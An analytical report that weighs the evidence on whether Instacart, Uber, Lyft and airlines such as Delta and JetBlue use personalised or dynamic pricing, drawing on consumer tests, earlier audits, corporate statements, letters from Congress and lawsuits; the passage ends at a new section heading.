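The researchers looked for signs of personalisation by comparing the prices people saw by age, race, gender, income and how often they had used Instacart. They tested these factors one at a time and together in a regression. The differences were small and not statistically meaningful. In WNYC's *Instacart’s AI-aided Pricing Experiments*, Derek Kravitz of Consumer Reports said the team had found nothing to suggest that prices were personalised to individual shoppers.

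A rough calculation suggests that this check would have a good chance of detecting an average gap of $1 between two groups of shoppers on a basket of roughly $100. It would probably miss a gap of 30 cents, or a large surcharge that affected only a few people. The calculation assumes that basket totals at each store have a standard deviation of $2.50 and that the researchers split the 193 shoppers into two equal groups, such as younger and older people. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then about 36 cents.

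The check also covered few of the data fields a seller might use. It didn't include past purchases, and volunteers who opened an Instacart account for the study had no purchase history there. The researchers didn't ask Safeway shoppers how often they had used Instacart, so the comparison by frequency of use relied entirely on the two Target stores. If Safeway had charged regular Instacart customers more, the researchers would have had no direct way to detect it.

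Shoppers at each store fell into four to eight groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. If Instacart had randomised prices separately for each product category, there should have been far more combinations of prices. Ten categories with two possible prices each, for example, would produce 1,024. Instacart therefore seems to have assigned each shopper to one group for the whole basket. It could have done this at random or by using shoppers' personal data, as either method could produce the same pattern.

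Having the same volunteers check prices at several stores would have helped show whether Instacart assigned people to price groups at random. If the same people had repeatedly been put in the groups with higher prices, Instacart would probably not have been making a new random assignment at each store, although it could have assigned people at random once and kept them in those groups.

Gardner and Gedye contrast Instacart's denials with patents held by Instacart and Eversight. The patents mention purchase history, age, gender, household size and income, and describe sorting customers into "subpopulations". Instacart said that patents use "overly broad language to preserve optionality", which is believable because companies often patent things they never build. The patents are evidence that Instacart had thought about using personal data, but they don't show how it assigned prices in September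 2025.

Random testing is the better-supported explanation for the differences in item prices. It fits Instacart's account and the lack of a visible link between prices and shoppers' characteristics, but the researchers can't rule out personalisation based on data they didn't collect. Random tests can also lead to personalised prices, as ZipRecruiter's did.

Instacart does openly allow personalised discounts. It told the researchers that food brands advertising on its platform "may use behavioral data" to decide on discounts and promotional offers. According to Groundwork Collaborative, Instacart's tools also let retailers and brands target offers based on whether a customer is new and how close they are to a competing store. Staples used a similar rule, based on distance to a competitor, for its online prices.

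### Earlier audits of online shops

Computer scientists had been trying to separate personalisation from noise for more than a decade. In 2012 Mikians and colleagues compared what online shops showed to computers in different countries, and to browsers that they had trained to resemble wealthy or thrifty shoppers. They found that some prices depended on location, and they found signs of steering, or showing some people more expensive products, as Orbitz did with Mac users. The Instacart volunteers couldn't have detected steering because the researchers told them exactly which items to add.

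In a follow-up, *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013), the team gave 340 people a browser extension that collected prices as they shopped. The team then systematically checked the retailers whose prices varied most, from several locations and with different browser settings. At several of these retailers, prices for the same product varied by 10% to 30%, and the researchers couldn't attribute the gaps to currency, shipping or tax. Because the team picked retailers where it had already seen variation, the result doesn't indicate how common it was across the web.

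*Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (Hannak et al., 2014) added a control for noise. The researchers recruited about 300 people to search 16 shopping and travel websites. Whenever one of them searched, two automated browsers with no personal history ran the same search at the same time. Any difference between the two browsers' results had to be noise, such as a stock update or a random test. The researchers counted a website as personalising only if real users' results differed from an automated browser's by more than the automated browsers' results differed from each other.

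Nine of the 16 websites showed some form of personalisation. To find out what caused it, Hannak and colleagues created fake accounts that differed in one respect at a time, such as the browser or the products they had viewed. Some travel websites offered lower hotel prices to people who had logged in. Expedia and Hotels.com put visitors into groups, apparently at random, and steered some groups towards more expensive hotels. As in Instacart's tests, these differences did not depend on anything the visitors had done.

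These audits are too old to show what any of the websites do now. But paired blank accounts would have strengthened the Instacart study considerably. If many new accounts with identical details had seen the same range of prices as the volunteers, Instacart's claim of random assignment would be much more convincing.

### Shelf labels and apps in physical shops

Electronic shelf labels are small screens that replace paper price tags, and shops can update them remotely. According to Customer Experience Dive, Walmart announced in 2026 that it aimed to install them in all its stores within a year. Walmart says the labels save staff from walking the aisles to swap tags. Opponents fear that shops will use them to raise prices whenever demand rises. Tennessee lawmakers considered a bill to ban the labels from food shops larger than 15,000 square feet.

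That fear is about dynamic pricing, since customers standing at the same shelf see the same price. To personalise the price on an electronic shelf label, the shop would have to recognise a customer as she approached, change the label for her, hide it from other customers and charge each person the right amount at the till. Price records from before and after a shop installed the labels could show whether its prices had started to change more often, but not whether it had charged two customers different prices at the same moment.

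Electronic labels make it easier for a chain to test prices. A chain with paper tags can charge different prices in different branches and compare sales, and Eversight works with both kinds of tag, but electronic labels would let the chain change prices much faster. Everyone in a branch would still see the same price at any given time, so volunteers filling identical carts from one store would find no price differences. They would have to compare branches, where rents, wages and local competition also affect prices.

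Instacart sells its own electronic labels, called Carrot Tags. When the investigators asked whether it used them for price tests, Instacart replied that the labels were "not currently integrated". Gardner and Gedye report that related wording disappeared from Instacart's website shortly afterwards. None of the five stores in the main study had electronic labels at the time.

A shop can personalise prices much more easily on a screen that only one customer sees than on a shelf label. Suppose a jar of peanut butter is labelled $4. Ben uses a $1 coupon from the shop's app and pays $3, while Ana pays $4. According to Jacobs, Kroger already uses purchase history and demographic data to tailor its loyalty discounts. Instacart supplies shops with Caper Carts, shopping trolleys with a screen. Groundwork Collaborative says that these can display offers based on where a shopper is in the store and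 on the history that Instacart holds about them. An investigator who photographed every shelf label would miss all of these discounts.

Apps and websites can also vary prices by location. New York requires companies that set prices with personal data to display a notice: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Target's website shows it at the bottom of a pop-up that opens when a customer clicks an icon next to the price. Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee treat the notice as an admission of surveillance pricing, but New York doesn't require companies to specify which data they used or whether the data raised the price. A retailer that only showed each visitor the prices at the nearest branch might display the same notice as one that charged richer customers more. To distinguish the two, a tester could log in to one account from several places and then,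 from a single place, compare accounts with different histories.

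## Price tests by outsiders in ride-hailing

Ride-hailing prices are much harder to test than grocery prices because they change more often. Uber says its fares change nearly every second, while a supermarket can keep the same price for eggs all day.

### From the meter to upfront pricing

Uber and Lyft used to charge much like taxis, with fixed rates per mile and per minute, some fees, and a surcharge at busy times. Suppose the rates were $2 to start, $1.50 a mile and 30 cents a minute. An eight-mile ride that took 30 minutes would cost $2 + $12 + $9 = $23, and any passenger could check the fare.

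Both apps began moving to upfront pricing around 2016, according to Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride*. An algorithm now quotes a fare for the whole trip before the rider books, using expected traffic, weather and short-term changes in supply and demand. Riders no longer have a formula to check the fare against, so they can only compare it with what other riders are quoted.

Drivers' pay has changed too. In the UK, Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, explain that this ended in London in early 2023, when Uber began to vary the passenger's fare and the driver's pay independently, so a fare can now go up without the driver earning more. *FairFare* (2025), a study of American drivers' trip records, reports that Uber doesn't disclose when or where it changed its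 pricing models in the US, and that Uber's website says the company may test prices in ways it doesn't describe.

### The Consumer Reports test

In March and April 2026, 174 volunteers checked Uber and Lyft fares for Consumer Reports, which had also worked on the Instacart study. In each of three online sessions, 33 to 65 volunteers looked up the same trips at about the same time and took screenshots. They covered 30 routes, 15 on each app, in 17 states, without booking any rides. In 12 further tests in Portland, Oregon, volunteers gathered in one place and bought the same rides at the same time.

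All 30 online routes had at least two groups of prices that were 5% or more apart, and the median gap between the lowest and highest price groups was 42.4%. On a Lyft route across Kansas City, 55 people saw 29 different prices. About half would have paid roughly $40, but seven would have paid less than $31 and a few as much as $65. In Portland, ten people who bought the same airport trip got eight different prices, a few of them discounted.

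Volunteers generally checked a route within six minutes of one another, and often within the same minute. Consumer Reports did not control for the number of drivers nearby, traffic, routing, estimated arrival times, the precision of each rider's location or network delays, most of which outsiders can't see. Derek Kravitz, the lead reporter, says in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Uber, Lyft, and Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) that the volunteers also differed in whether they had location settings switched on and whether they belonged to Uber One, Uber's membership scheme.

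The 42.4% figure also includes discounts. On one Florida route, the highest fare in the data, $89.05, is what a volunteer called David would have paid after a discount from $98.95. Uber and Lyft both say they personalise discounts, so the gap could be large even if they set every base price from market conditions alone. Testing their denials therefore requires looking at base prices separately.

### Atlanta and Phoenix

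Consumer Reports published enough detail about two of the routes to do this. Everyone in each group took their screenshot within the same minute.

| | Atlanta (Lyft) | Phoenix (Uber) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 8:26 p.m. | 5:47 p.m. |
| Volunteers | 37 | 18 |
| Main base prices | $12.92 to $12.94, or $14.99 | About $55, $57, $58 and $60 |
| Gap between lowest and highest base price | 16% | About 9% |
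| Prices after discounts | $2.28 to $14.99 | $41.21 to $56.96 |

In Atlanta, most of the variation came from discounts. The two base prices were about $2 apart, but the final prices varied by almost $13. The $2.28 fare included a discount of at least 82%.

The $2 difference in base prices is harder to explain. Lyft may have changed its price partway through the minute, so that early and late requests got different fares. It may have been running a random price test. Or it may have assigned prices using data about the riders, which Lyft denies. The screenshots fit all three explanations because they show the time only to the minute. If Consumer Reports had known the second of each request, it could have checked whether the two prices kept alternating, which would have ruled out a single price change.

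In Phoenix, 13 of the 18 riders got a promotion. Some discounts were 5% or 10%, and others were odd amounts such as $8.24. Uber may have reached the odd amounts by taking ordinary percentages off $54.95, the lowest of the four base prices. A 15% discount on that fare is $8.24, and a 25% discount leaves $41.21, the lowest price anyone saw.

Nobody in Phoenix would have paid more than $56.96, so everyone with a base price of about $58 or $60 must have had a discount. We would see this if Uber raised people's base prices before giving them a discount. But most of the group had discounts, so it could easily be a coincidence. If four people saw those higher base prices, for example, there is a 23% chance that all four had discounts anyway.

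### Why the published figures changed

When Consumer Reports published its investigation in June, it put the median gap at about 50% and said that nearly 11% of advertised discounts were fake. In a letter to the FTC on 7 July, it gave these figures as 42.4% and 12.4% for the same test (Consumer Reports, 2026).

Uber wrote to Consumer Reports on 25 June, saying it had identified the volunteers from anonymised data and found three mistakes. One volunteer, whose $94.96 fare had been the article's opening example, had entered a different place with the same name on a Florida route. Another had typed the wrong address for a trip from Idaho to Washington, though removing that fare did not change the route's price gap. On five routes, the third had set the app to show Uber Reserve trips, which usually cost more than ordinary ones.

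Consumer Reports removed all these fares and says both figures changed because of the corrections, mainly the one for Uber Reserve. One volunteer's wrong setting seems to have added about seven percentage points to the headline result. The gap between the highest and lowest prices is very sensitive to such errors and tends to grow with the number of volunteers.

The share of fake discounts probably rose because of how Consumer Reports defined them. It called a discount fake if the discounted fare was higher than the median undiscounted fare for the same route. Removing some expensive undiscounted fares would lower that median, so more discounted fares would be above it.

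On 16 June, Uber said that it couldn't match the data from Consumer Reports with its own databases, but the corrections showed that it had done so by 25 June. Kravitz says Uber re-identified all 174 volunteers, even though the online testers hadn't booked anything. If Uber's records include the exact time of each fare request, they could show whether people who asked at the same moment got the same base price.

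### How Uber and Lyft explain the differences

Both companies deny personalising base prices. Consumer Reports does not dispute this, but it questions whether market forces alone can explain the price differences it found. Some of the coverage did not make this distinction. A week after the investigation appeared, the Office of Rep. Chris Deluzio's *Monopoly Busters Caucus Co-Chairs Press Uber and Lyft* (2026) referred to reports of "AI-driven surveillance pricing".

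The companies' best argument concerns timing. Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) says that fares can change within seconds and that the app briefly holds each quote while the rider decides. Two people could therefore request fares at different times and still take their screenshots in the same minute. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School was too generous when he told Consumer Reports that it had "controlled for time and supply and demand", since Consumer Reports lists driver supply among the things it didn't control for.

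Uber also blames GPS errors, which can make phones lying side by side appear up to 32 feet apart. These errors may have mattered in Portland, but they probably explain little of the fare differences in the three online sessions. Those sessions covered 17 states, so most volunteers must have typed in a pickup address instead of using their own location. GPS errors would also tend to cause small differences. In CBS News' *Traffic, distance and algorithms?*, eight people in a Los Angeles conference room checked five routes with their phones side by side, and the fares often differed by only a couple of cents. The gap between the $12.92 and $12.94 fares in Atlanta looks like this kind of noise, but the jump to $14.99 doesn't.

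Lyft argues that the test itself changed the prices. In *Let's Talk About Lyft Pricing* (2026), Sid Patil, who runs Lyft's marketplace, writes that when several people check the same route at once, the company's algorithm treats this as a surge in demand. Uber makes a similar argument. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who has audited both companies' pricing for San Francisco, doubted that a few dozen people could have such a large effect, except perhaps somewhere very busy at rush hour. If Lyft is right, people who checked early in a session should generally have seen lower base prices than people who checked late. Repeating the test with groups of different sizes would also show how strong the effect is.

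Uber adds that over 80% of the base prices in the data it received were within 5% of the median for their route. This is compatible with the 42.4% gap Consumer Reports reported, because that gap is between the extremes after discounts, while Uber's figure describes what most people saw before discounts. Uber's figure suggests that most riders' base prices don't vary much, whatever the cause, but it doesn't explain the fares that were further from the median.

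Keith Chen, Uber's former head of economic research, thinks the many identical fares show that the apps have an underlying baseline price. That seems right for many of the routes, but the people who saw other fares may have asked at a different moment, been part of a random price test, or belonged to a group that the software treated differently.

The volunteers told Consumer Reports about their demographics and how often they used the apps, but the article doesn't compare base prices by any of these answers, which could have helped test for personalised pricing. It does describe a Lyft patent that outlines a score for a rider's willingness to pay, and Uber patents that describe using a person's typing speed and the angle of the phone. Like Instacart's patents, these show what the companies have considered, not what they do.

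### Are the discounts real?

Consumer Reports' test for fake discounts has a serious flaw, as an example from Uber shows. Suppose the median fare on a route is $10, but conditions have changed and one rider's trip costs $12. A $1 promotion lowers the fare to $11. Consumer Reports would call this discount fake because $11 is more than the $10 median, even though the rider saved a dollar. The more base prices vary for ordinary reasons, the more genuine discounts the test will count as fake, especially small ones.

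A better approach is to compare the crossed-out prices that some riders see with the fares that other riders see at the same time without a discount. If the discounts are genuine, the two should be about the same. On a short route in Miami, most of the crossed-out prices were around $22.13, but riders who saw no discount had fares of about $14.95. Of the 24 riders with a supposed discount, 19 would also have paid within a dollar of $14.95.

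A change in demand wouldn't normally produce this pattern, because it should affect people with and without discounts alike. But Uber explains some of the crossed-out prices differently. On a Florida route, a volunteer called Tessa saw $82.08 crossed out and replaced by $65.95, with the banner "Fares lower than usual". Forty other riders saw fares between $65.93 and $65.99. Uber says the banner compares the current fare with past ones and doesn't advertise a discount. If so, Tessa got the same base price as the other riders, and $82.08 was the usual fare.

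This would clear Uber of inflating Tessa's base price, but it doesn't make the display much less misleading, because shops cross out prices to advertise discounts, and experts told Consumer Reports that riders were unlikely to notice the difference. It also doesn't explain why another volunteer, Chuck, saw the same $65.95 fare with no comparison.

Lyft says that it never inflates a price before discounting it. Patil gives the example of a rider who gets a discount at 2:00 p.m. and another who sees a lower base price at 2:03 because demand has fallen. This is possible, but it is a less convincing explanation when people check at the same time. In the CBS News test, one person with a 5% Lyft discount was still quoted a fare about 50 cents higher than people without one. A single case could be due to timing, so to establish a pattern, testers would have to show that riders with discounts repeatedly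 get higher base prices than riders who check at the same moment without them.

In its letter to the FTC, Consumer Reports makes the more radical suggestion that any claim of a discount on Uber or Lyft may be inherently deceptive. The agency's guides on deceptive pricing treat a former price as genuine if the seller regularly offered it for "a reasonably substantial period of time", and fares that change every second can't meet that standard. Taken literally, this would make it deceptive to advertise even the rider's genuine $1 saving in Uber's example. The FTC also largely stopped enforcing the guides more than 50 years ago.

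Advertised discounts, genuine or not, have become much more common. Researchers at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, analysed roughly 20 million American rides from 2023 and found discounts on 8.5% of Uber rides and 1.9% of Lyft rides. By 2025 the shares were 11.67% and 21.25%. A denial that covers only base prices is therefore less informative about what people pay than it used to be, particularly at Lyft.

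Nearly half of the quotes in the Consumer Reports test came with a supposed discount, a far higher share than in the Nevada data. One reason may be that Consumer Reports counted messages like Tessa's. Another may be that the Nevada researchers looked at rides people took, while most of the Consumer Reports volunteers were only checking prices, and checking without booking may itself prompt discounts.

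*Leaving Money on the Dashboard* (Fossett, Luca and Xu, 2025), an audit of New York fares in February 2025, supports this second explanation. The researchers used one phone, with one new account on each app, to collect 2,238 matched pairs of Uber and Lyft quotes without taking a ride. Uber offered discounts on 90% of the trips, while Lyft offered none. After the first two days, Uber's discounts settled at about 30%. The researchers suggest that Uber may have noticed that the account kept checking prices but never booked, and predicted that a discount would change its behaviour. They couldn't test this with only one account on each app.

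Patil defends Lyft by citing the same audit, which found that Uber's and Lyft's base prices for identical trips differed by 14% on average, with neither app consistently cheaper. This finding compares two companies' prices for one person, so it doesn't show whether either company charges different people different prices.

### When the route reveals something about the rider

Tests that compare identical trips cannot detect price differences that depend on where people are going. Consumer Reports cites a study of Chicago in which Uber and Lyft fares were higher for trips linked to lower-income and non-white neighbourhoods. Lyft called the study "deeply flawed" because it relied on neighbourhood demographics instead of driver data.

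This objection is partly right, because the average income of a neighbourhood doesn't show who took a particular ride, and fares might be higher there because few drivers are nearby. But residents could pay more even if Lyft knows nothing about them individually, as with Staples' online prices. Fifty volunteers who all enter the same Chicago address won't detect price differences between neighbourhoods.

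Airport trips provide similar evidence. In *Does Uber Benefit Travelers by Price Discrimination?*, Chang, Winston and Yan (2022) found that Uber fares from airports in Los Angeles, New York and San Francisco to local hotels were higher when the hotels had more expensive rooms. Chang's earlier presentation, *Route-based Price Discrimination* (2020), explains that guests at expensive hotels are probably willing to pay more for a ride, so a link between fares and room prices suggests price discrimination if it remains after accounting for other things that affect fares. The result depends on how well the researchers accounted for those other things. For instance, an expensive hotel might be slow for drivers to reach.

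Higher fares to a hotel aren't personalised pricing if everyone making the trip gets the same fare, since the route is part of the market state. But the destination is still a proxy for the rider's budget. Lyft openly lists origin and destination among the inputs to its base prices, so it could charge more for trips to luxury hotels without contradicting its denial. This might not be bad for travellers overall, since Chang and colleagues found that letting ride-hailing companies price discriminate made travellers better off on average by giving them more travel options. Consumer Reports mentions the higher fares but not this result.

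### Who receives the extra money

Fares can also rise for everyone without personalisation. Binns and colleagues studied this with the records of 258 UK drivers, who used their legal right to obtain their data from Uber. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024 and come from Uber's own systems, so they are far more detailed than screenshots.

In the year after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, passengers paid more and Uber's median share of the fare rose. On some trips, its share reached 50%. Most drivers earned less per hour, and they spent more unpaid time waiting for work. Drivers' pay for a trip also became harder to predict from similar past trips. The drivers volunteered for the study, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as changes in the number of drivers. But the results fit what we would expect when a company can raise the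 fare without raising the driver's pay.

The share of fares Uber keeps in the US is disputed, largely because of insurance. *FairFare* found an average of 30% across 76,625 rides by 45 drivers between 2017 and 2024. Consumer Reports compared riders' and drivers' receipts in Portland and calculated that the two companies kept between 43% and 49.5%. Uber says its share is around 20% after insurance costs, which made up 31% of the average fare in California in December 2025. It also argues that the Portland test exaggerated its share because drivers waited next to the riders and so earned very little for travelling to the pickup. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the British records, which come from drivers' ordinary work.

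## Airlines: what company documents and statements show

The public argument about airlines relies less on price tests than on what executives told investors, what software vendors told airlines and what Delta told Congress. Readers can easily misread these statements if they don't know how airlines normally set fares.

### How an airline prices a seat

An airline starts with a list of fares for each route and attaches rules to them. In a letter to three senators, Delta (2025) said that it files its fares several times a day through ATPCO, a company that publishes fares for the industry. The rules cover conditions such as how far ahead the customer must book, how long the trip lasts and whether the ticket is refundable. They sort travellers without identifying anyone. For example, someone who has to fly to Chicago in four days can't meet a 14-day advance purchase rule, so she pays more than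 a tourist who booked months ahead.

A fare on the list may not be on sale. Airlines group fares into classes, often called buckets, and open or close them according to how many people they expect to book later. Suppose a plane has 100 seats, tourists book early at $200, and business travellers book late at $400. Selling a seat early brings in $200 for certain. Holding it back brings in $400, but only if enough late bookers turn up. With invented forecasts, the sums are:

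| Seat held back | Chance of selling it late | Expected revenue if held | Revenue if sold early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th | 80% | $320 | $200 |
| 30th | 50% | $200 | $200 |
| 40th | 20% | $80 | $200 |

The airline should hold back about 30 seats and close the $200 class once it has sold 70. If Ana buys the seventieth seat, Ben sees $400 a second later, although the airline knows nothing about either of them.

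Airlines have traditionally set fares separately from the number of seats available at each fare, although a textbook airline would choose both together. Leff (2026), in *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs*, a post on his travel blog, describes one group that sets the grid of fares and another that decides which of those fares stay on sale. If the best price for a half-empty flight is $290 and the grid contains only $200 and $400, the second group can't offer it. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said on a podcast in August 2026 that the company uses only a small fraction of its data on pricing and revenue, and that much of its technology is backward-looking. He was explaining how much AI could add, so he had some reason to stress the shortcomings.

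Newer technology lets airlines tailor their offers more precisely. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by six technologists including a former FTC chief technologist, explains New Distribution Capability, a standard that the International Air Transport Association has been developing since 2012. When a traveller searches on a site such as Expedia, the site can send the airline her frequent flyer number, and the airline can reply with flights and prices chosen for her. An airline can do the same on its own website as easily as any other online shop. But an airline might use the number only to offer its best customers a free bag, so the standard doesn't show that anyone pays a personalised fare.

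### What Delta told investors

Delta began working with Fetcherr, an Israeli company that sells AI pricing software to airlines, in about 2023. At an investor event in November 2024, Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, said that Fetcherr's system was pricing about 1% of the network. PaxEx.Aero, an aviation website, quotes him as saying that Delta wanted to "get inside the mind of our consumer" and was completely re-engineering how it set prices. Delta planned to merge two traditional jobs into "offer management", in which software generates one price for each request. Hauenstein compared the AI to a "super analyst" that never stops working.

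He also said that Delta would have a price available "on that flight, on that time, to you, the individual". The more natural reading is that Delta hoped the price would eventually depend on who was asking. He could have meant only that the software calculates a fresh price for each request, so two people who asked at the same moment would get the same fare, but then "to you, the individual" would add nothing.

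The plan became controversial after an earnings call on 10 July 2025. An analyst asked how far the Fetcherr rollout had got, and Hauenstein replied that it covered about 3% of domestic business, with a goal of about 20% by the end of the year (AlphaStreet, *Delta Air Lines, Inc (DAL) Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). He said Delta was still in a "heavy testing phase" and would take its time, because the models needed training and a rushed rollout might produce "unwanted answers".

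He did not mention individual passengers in that reply, but six days later Fortune (2025) reported that Delta planned for 20% of its ticket prices to be "individually determined using AI". This wording combined the rollout target from July with the ambition from the previous November. Software can set 20% of fares and still quote everyone the same price for the same seat at the same moment.

### What Delta told Congress

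In a letter to Bastian on 21 July, Senators Ruben Gallego, Richard Blumenthal and Mark Warner warned that fares could rise to each passenger's "pain point" (Senator Warner's office, 2025). They asked which data trained the system, how many passengers saw its fares, and whether prices varied between the app, the website and a browser in private mode. They also asked what the 20% was a percentage of, since it could refer to routes, advertised fares or tickets sold.

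Peter Carter, an executive vice president at Delta, replied ten days later. He denied that Delta used personal data to target customers with individual prices, or planned to. The inputs he described all belong to the market state:

- purchases and demand for each route and flight, in aggregate
- rival airlines' offers and schedules
- how well each route is performing
- costs, including fuel

Carter said that Fetcherr's software recommends raising or lowering fares, and that Delta's analysts "oversee and fine-tune the recommendations". He also said that Delta gives Fetcherr no personal information.

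Analysts probably could not check every recommendation. Carter put the number of fares on sale at any time in the tens of millions. Even 3% of ten million is 300,000 fares, and at ten seconds each, checking them once would take more than 100 people a full working day. Carter didn't say how the checking works, but presumably analysts set limits and look at unusual cases, while most changes go through without individual review. Knowing how much analysts check would help less in establishing whether Delta personalises prices than in judging how much its staff would know if it did.

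Carter's best argument was that Delta files its fares publicly, with rules that apply to everyone. An airline that sells only filed fares can't invent a price for Ben alone, but it could still personalise what he pays by choosing which filed fares to show him. In the earlier example, the airline could tell Ben that the $200 class had closed while still selling it to Ana. Carter wrote that all customers have access to the same fares, which would rule this out if true. A list of filed fares can't confirm his claim because it doesn't show which classes each shopper saw.

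Carter also pointed out that customers can compare prices without signing in. This helps shoppers check their fares, but Georgetown Law notes that a website can still track them by location, device and browsing. The technologists also asked what Delta counts as personal data. A company might leave out names and email addresses but still use a frequent flyer number, which belongs to one person. It could also charge people different prices based on browser type and approximate location, without identifying any of them.

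Leff calls Delta's answer "technically careful but misleading". He accepts that the airline's current system doesn't use personal data, but objects that Delta avoided the question of where its pricing was heading. An airline can learn a lot about what a traveller will pay from her device, her searches during one visit and whether she arrived through a corporate booking portal. Some of these inputs are proxies, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a price based on them is personalised.

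In a November 2025 letter published by Representative Chuy Garcia's office (2025), twenty-four members of the House of Representatives said that Delta had failed to answer any of the senators' substantive questions. That is a little unfair, since Carter had described the kinds of data used, but he hadn't explained the 20%, listed the routes or said how many passengers were affected. The House members asked more precisely whether Delta accepts Fetcherr's recommendations by default, and whether it sets individual prices using any data, "personal" or not.

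Their letter also shows how easily evidence about dynamic pricing can be mistaken for evidence about personalised pricing. They wrote that a Yale study had found that individualised pricing raises airline revenue by up to 5%, but *Dynamic Price Competition*, the paper they cite, is about how competing airlines change fares over time as seats sell.

### What the software vendors advertised

Fetcherr's marketing fits Hauenstein's ambition better than Carter's letter. Georgetown Law quotes a Fetcherr blog post from December 2024 that listed a customer's lifetime value, past purchases and the context of each search as factors in "a truly personalized offer". The post described a move from "segments of thousands" to "segments of one". Fetcherr had removed the post by September 2025.

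Fetcherr may have deleted the post because it revealed too much, because it exaggerated what the product could do, or because a customer was in trouble with Congress, so the deletion isn't an admission. Fetcherr also sells to Virgin Atlantic, WestJet and several other airlines, and a blog post aimed at all of them doesn't show which features Delta bought. The senators also quoted Fetcherr's chief executive, Roy Cohen, as saying that the company trains its engine on "all the data we can get our hands on". That could include personal data, or it could mean only years of fares and bookings with the names removed.

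According to Groundwork Collaborative's *Amid Delta's AI Pricing Scheme, Groundwork Applauds Congressional Action*, British Airways sets prices with software from PROS, using customers' booking history, loyalty activity and online behaviour. That would be personalised pricing if the data affect the fare each customer sees. Groundwork Collaborative also criticises Lufthansa, which it says uses PROS to raise fares during holidays and bad weather, but this is dynamic pricing because the fares rise for everyone.

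Like Instacart's sales pages, these documents are good evidence of capability, and Hauenstein's remarks are also evidence of intention, at least in November 2024. None of them records a fare that an airline quoted to anyone. The speakers also had reasons to slant their statements, because investors like to hear that a company will earn more from each customer and senators like to hear the opposite.

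### What happened to the rollout

Delta's target date has passed, but its later statements don't settle whether it reached 20%. In FactSet's *Morgan Stanley Global Consumer & Retail Conference* (2025), a transcript from 3 December, Bastian gives no figure for the rollout and says that AI can improve the speed and efficiency of pricing, "not how we price". That is hard to reconcile with the complete re-engineering Hauenstein described a year earlier. Delta may have scaled back its plans or only become more careful about describing them.

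In August 2026 Bastian said that AI could raise Delta's profits by 50%. Most of his explanation concerned costs. On revenue, he mentioned better decisions about managing "different buckets", which sounds like ordinary revenue management. Leff claimed in his headline that Delta would set a different price for every passenger, but Bastian didn't say that in the remarks Leff quotes. Delta told the Atlanta station WSB-TV that AI already assists with some pricing decisions, and repeated that it doesn't use personal information to set fares (*Delta CEO says AI could mean higher profits*, 2026).

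A lawsuit may produce better evidence. Novak (2026), in *Delta Air Lines Sued Over Alleged AI Surveillance Pricing*, reports that eight plaintiffs have brought a proposed class action in a federal court in Georgia against Delta, Fetcherr and Sabre, another technology company that Delta uses. They allege that Delta feeds customers' data to both companies, whose AI systems set the price each customer pays. They also say that Delta obtains information from credit checking agencies and other third parties. Delta declined to comment on the case but repeated, word for word, its denial from the 2025 letter.

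Airlines need a good deal of personal information to issue tickets and meet immigration rules, so collecting it doesn't mean they use it to set prices. The plaintiffs accept that Delta may share data for those purposes. But Carter's statement that Fetcherr receives no personal information is unusually easy to check for anyone with access to the data Delta sends it. The court or the FTC could order Delta to hand over those records. The FTC asked Delta, United and JetBlue for documents in October 2026.

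Delta faces a different allegation over ATPCO, the public filing system that Carter cited in the airline's defence. Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange* describes a claim by two ticket buyers that Delta, JetBlue and other big airlines keep fares high by sharing pricing information through the system. If the buyers are right, passengers could be overpaying even without personalised pricing. The House members raised a related worry about rival airlines all taking recommendations from Fetcherr.

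### Cookies and the JetBlue dispute

Many travellers believe that airlines raise the fare when they recognise someone repeating a search. In April 2026 JetBlue appeared to confirm this. A customer complained on X that a fare had risen by $230 in a day while he was trying to get to a funeral. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), a JetBlue account advised him to clear his cache and cookies or book in an incognito window. JetBlue deleted the reply, but others had already taken screenshots.

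Four days later, Andrew Phillips of New York sued JetBlue. Claim Depot reports that he had visited the airline's website in December 2025 to book a flight to Florida. He alleges that JetBlue uses online trackers to set fares, including when a shopper closes the window and comes back later, and that it shares customers' data with other companies for the same purpose. Faegre Drinker lists a second proposed class action against JetBlue, brought by a plaintiff named Squire.

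JetBlue told Gizmodo that it "does not use personal information or web browsing history to set individual pricing". It also said that it doesn't use AI to set ticket prices, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Accuses JetBlue of Using Customers' Personal Data to Raise Air Fares* (2026).

The deleted reply is weak evidence against this. Whoever wrote it may have known how JetBlue sets fares, but may equally have been repeating a popular belief or standard advice for a faulty website, since clearing a cache can help when a browser is showing an out-of-date page. We would also expect a $230 jump in a day if a cheap fare class sold out or the deadline for an advance purchase fare passed overnight.

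A win for Phillips wouldn't necessarily prove the allegation about fares. He concedes in his complaint that "surveillance pricing is not illegal in the United States" and bases his claim on secret data collection instead. A court could find that JetBlue collected his data unlawfully without deciding whether the data affected his fare.

Some travel advice still favours clearing cookies. Fortune (2026) quoted an adviser named Quinlan who said this was "still worth doing" because websites can use browsing history to adjust prices. Quinlan also warned that flight prices change constantly. Travellers therefore can't learn much from clearing cookies and checking the fare again. If Ana clears her cookies after a fare has risen, and another customer's cancellation happens to reopen the $200 class, she will probably conclude that the airline had been tracking her.

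Hannak and colleagues found lower hotel prices for logged-in visitors, which suggests that being recognised can also help a traveller. Their finding doesn't show what happens when someone keeps searching for a flight.

The belief would be fairly easy to test by adapting their method. A tester could search for a flight repeatedly in one browser, then request the fare at the same second in that browser and in two blank ones. If the blank browsers showed matching fares and the browser with a history showed higher ones across many flights, that would suggest the airline was using search history to set fares.

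The two letters from Congress to Delta and Georgetown Law's brief cite no tests of airline fares comparable to the tests of Instacart, Uber and Lyft. Anyone testing airline fares would also need to record the fare class and ticket rules, because a $290 refundable ticket and a $200 non-refundable one can be for the same seat.

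## Evidence that governments have demanded from firms

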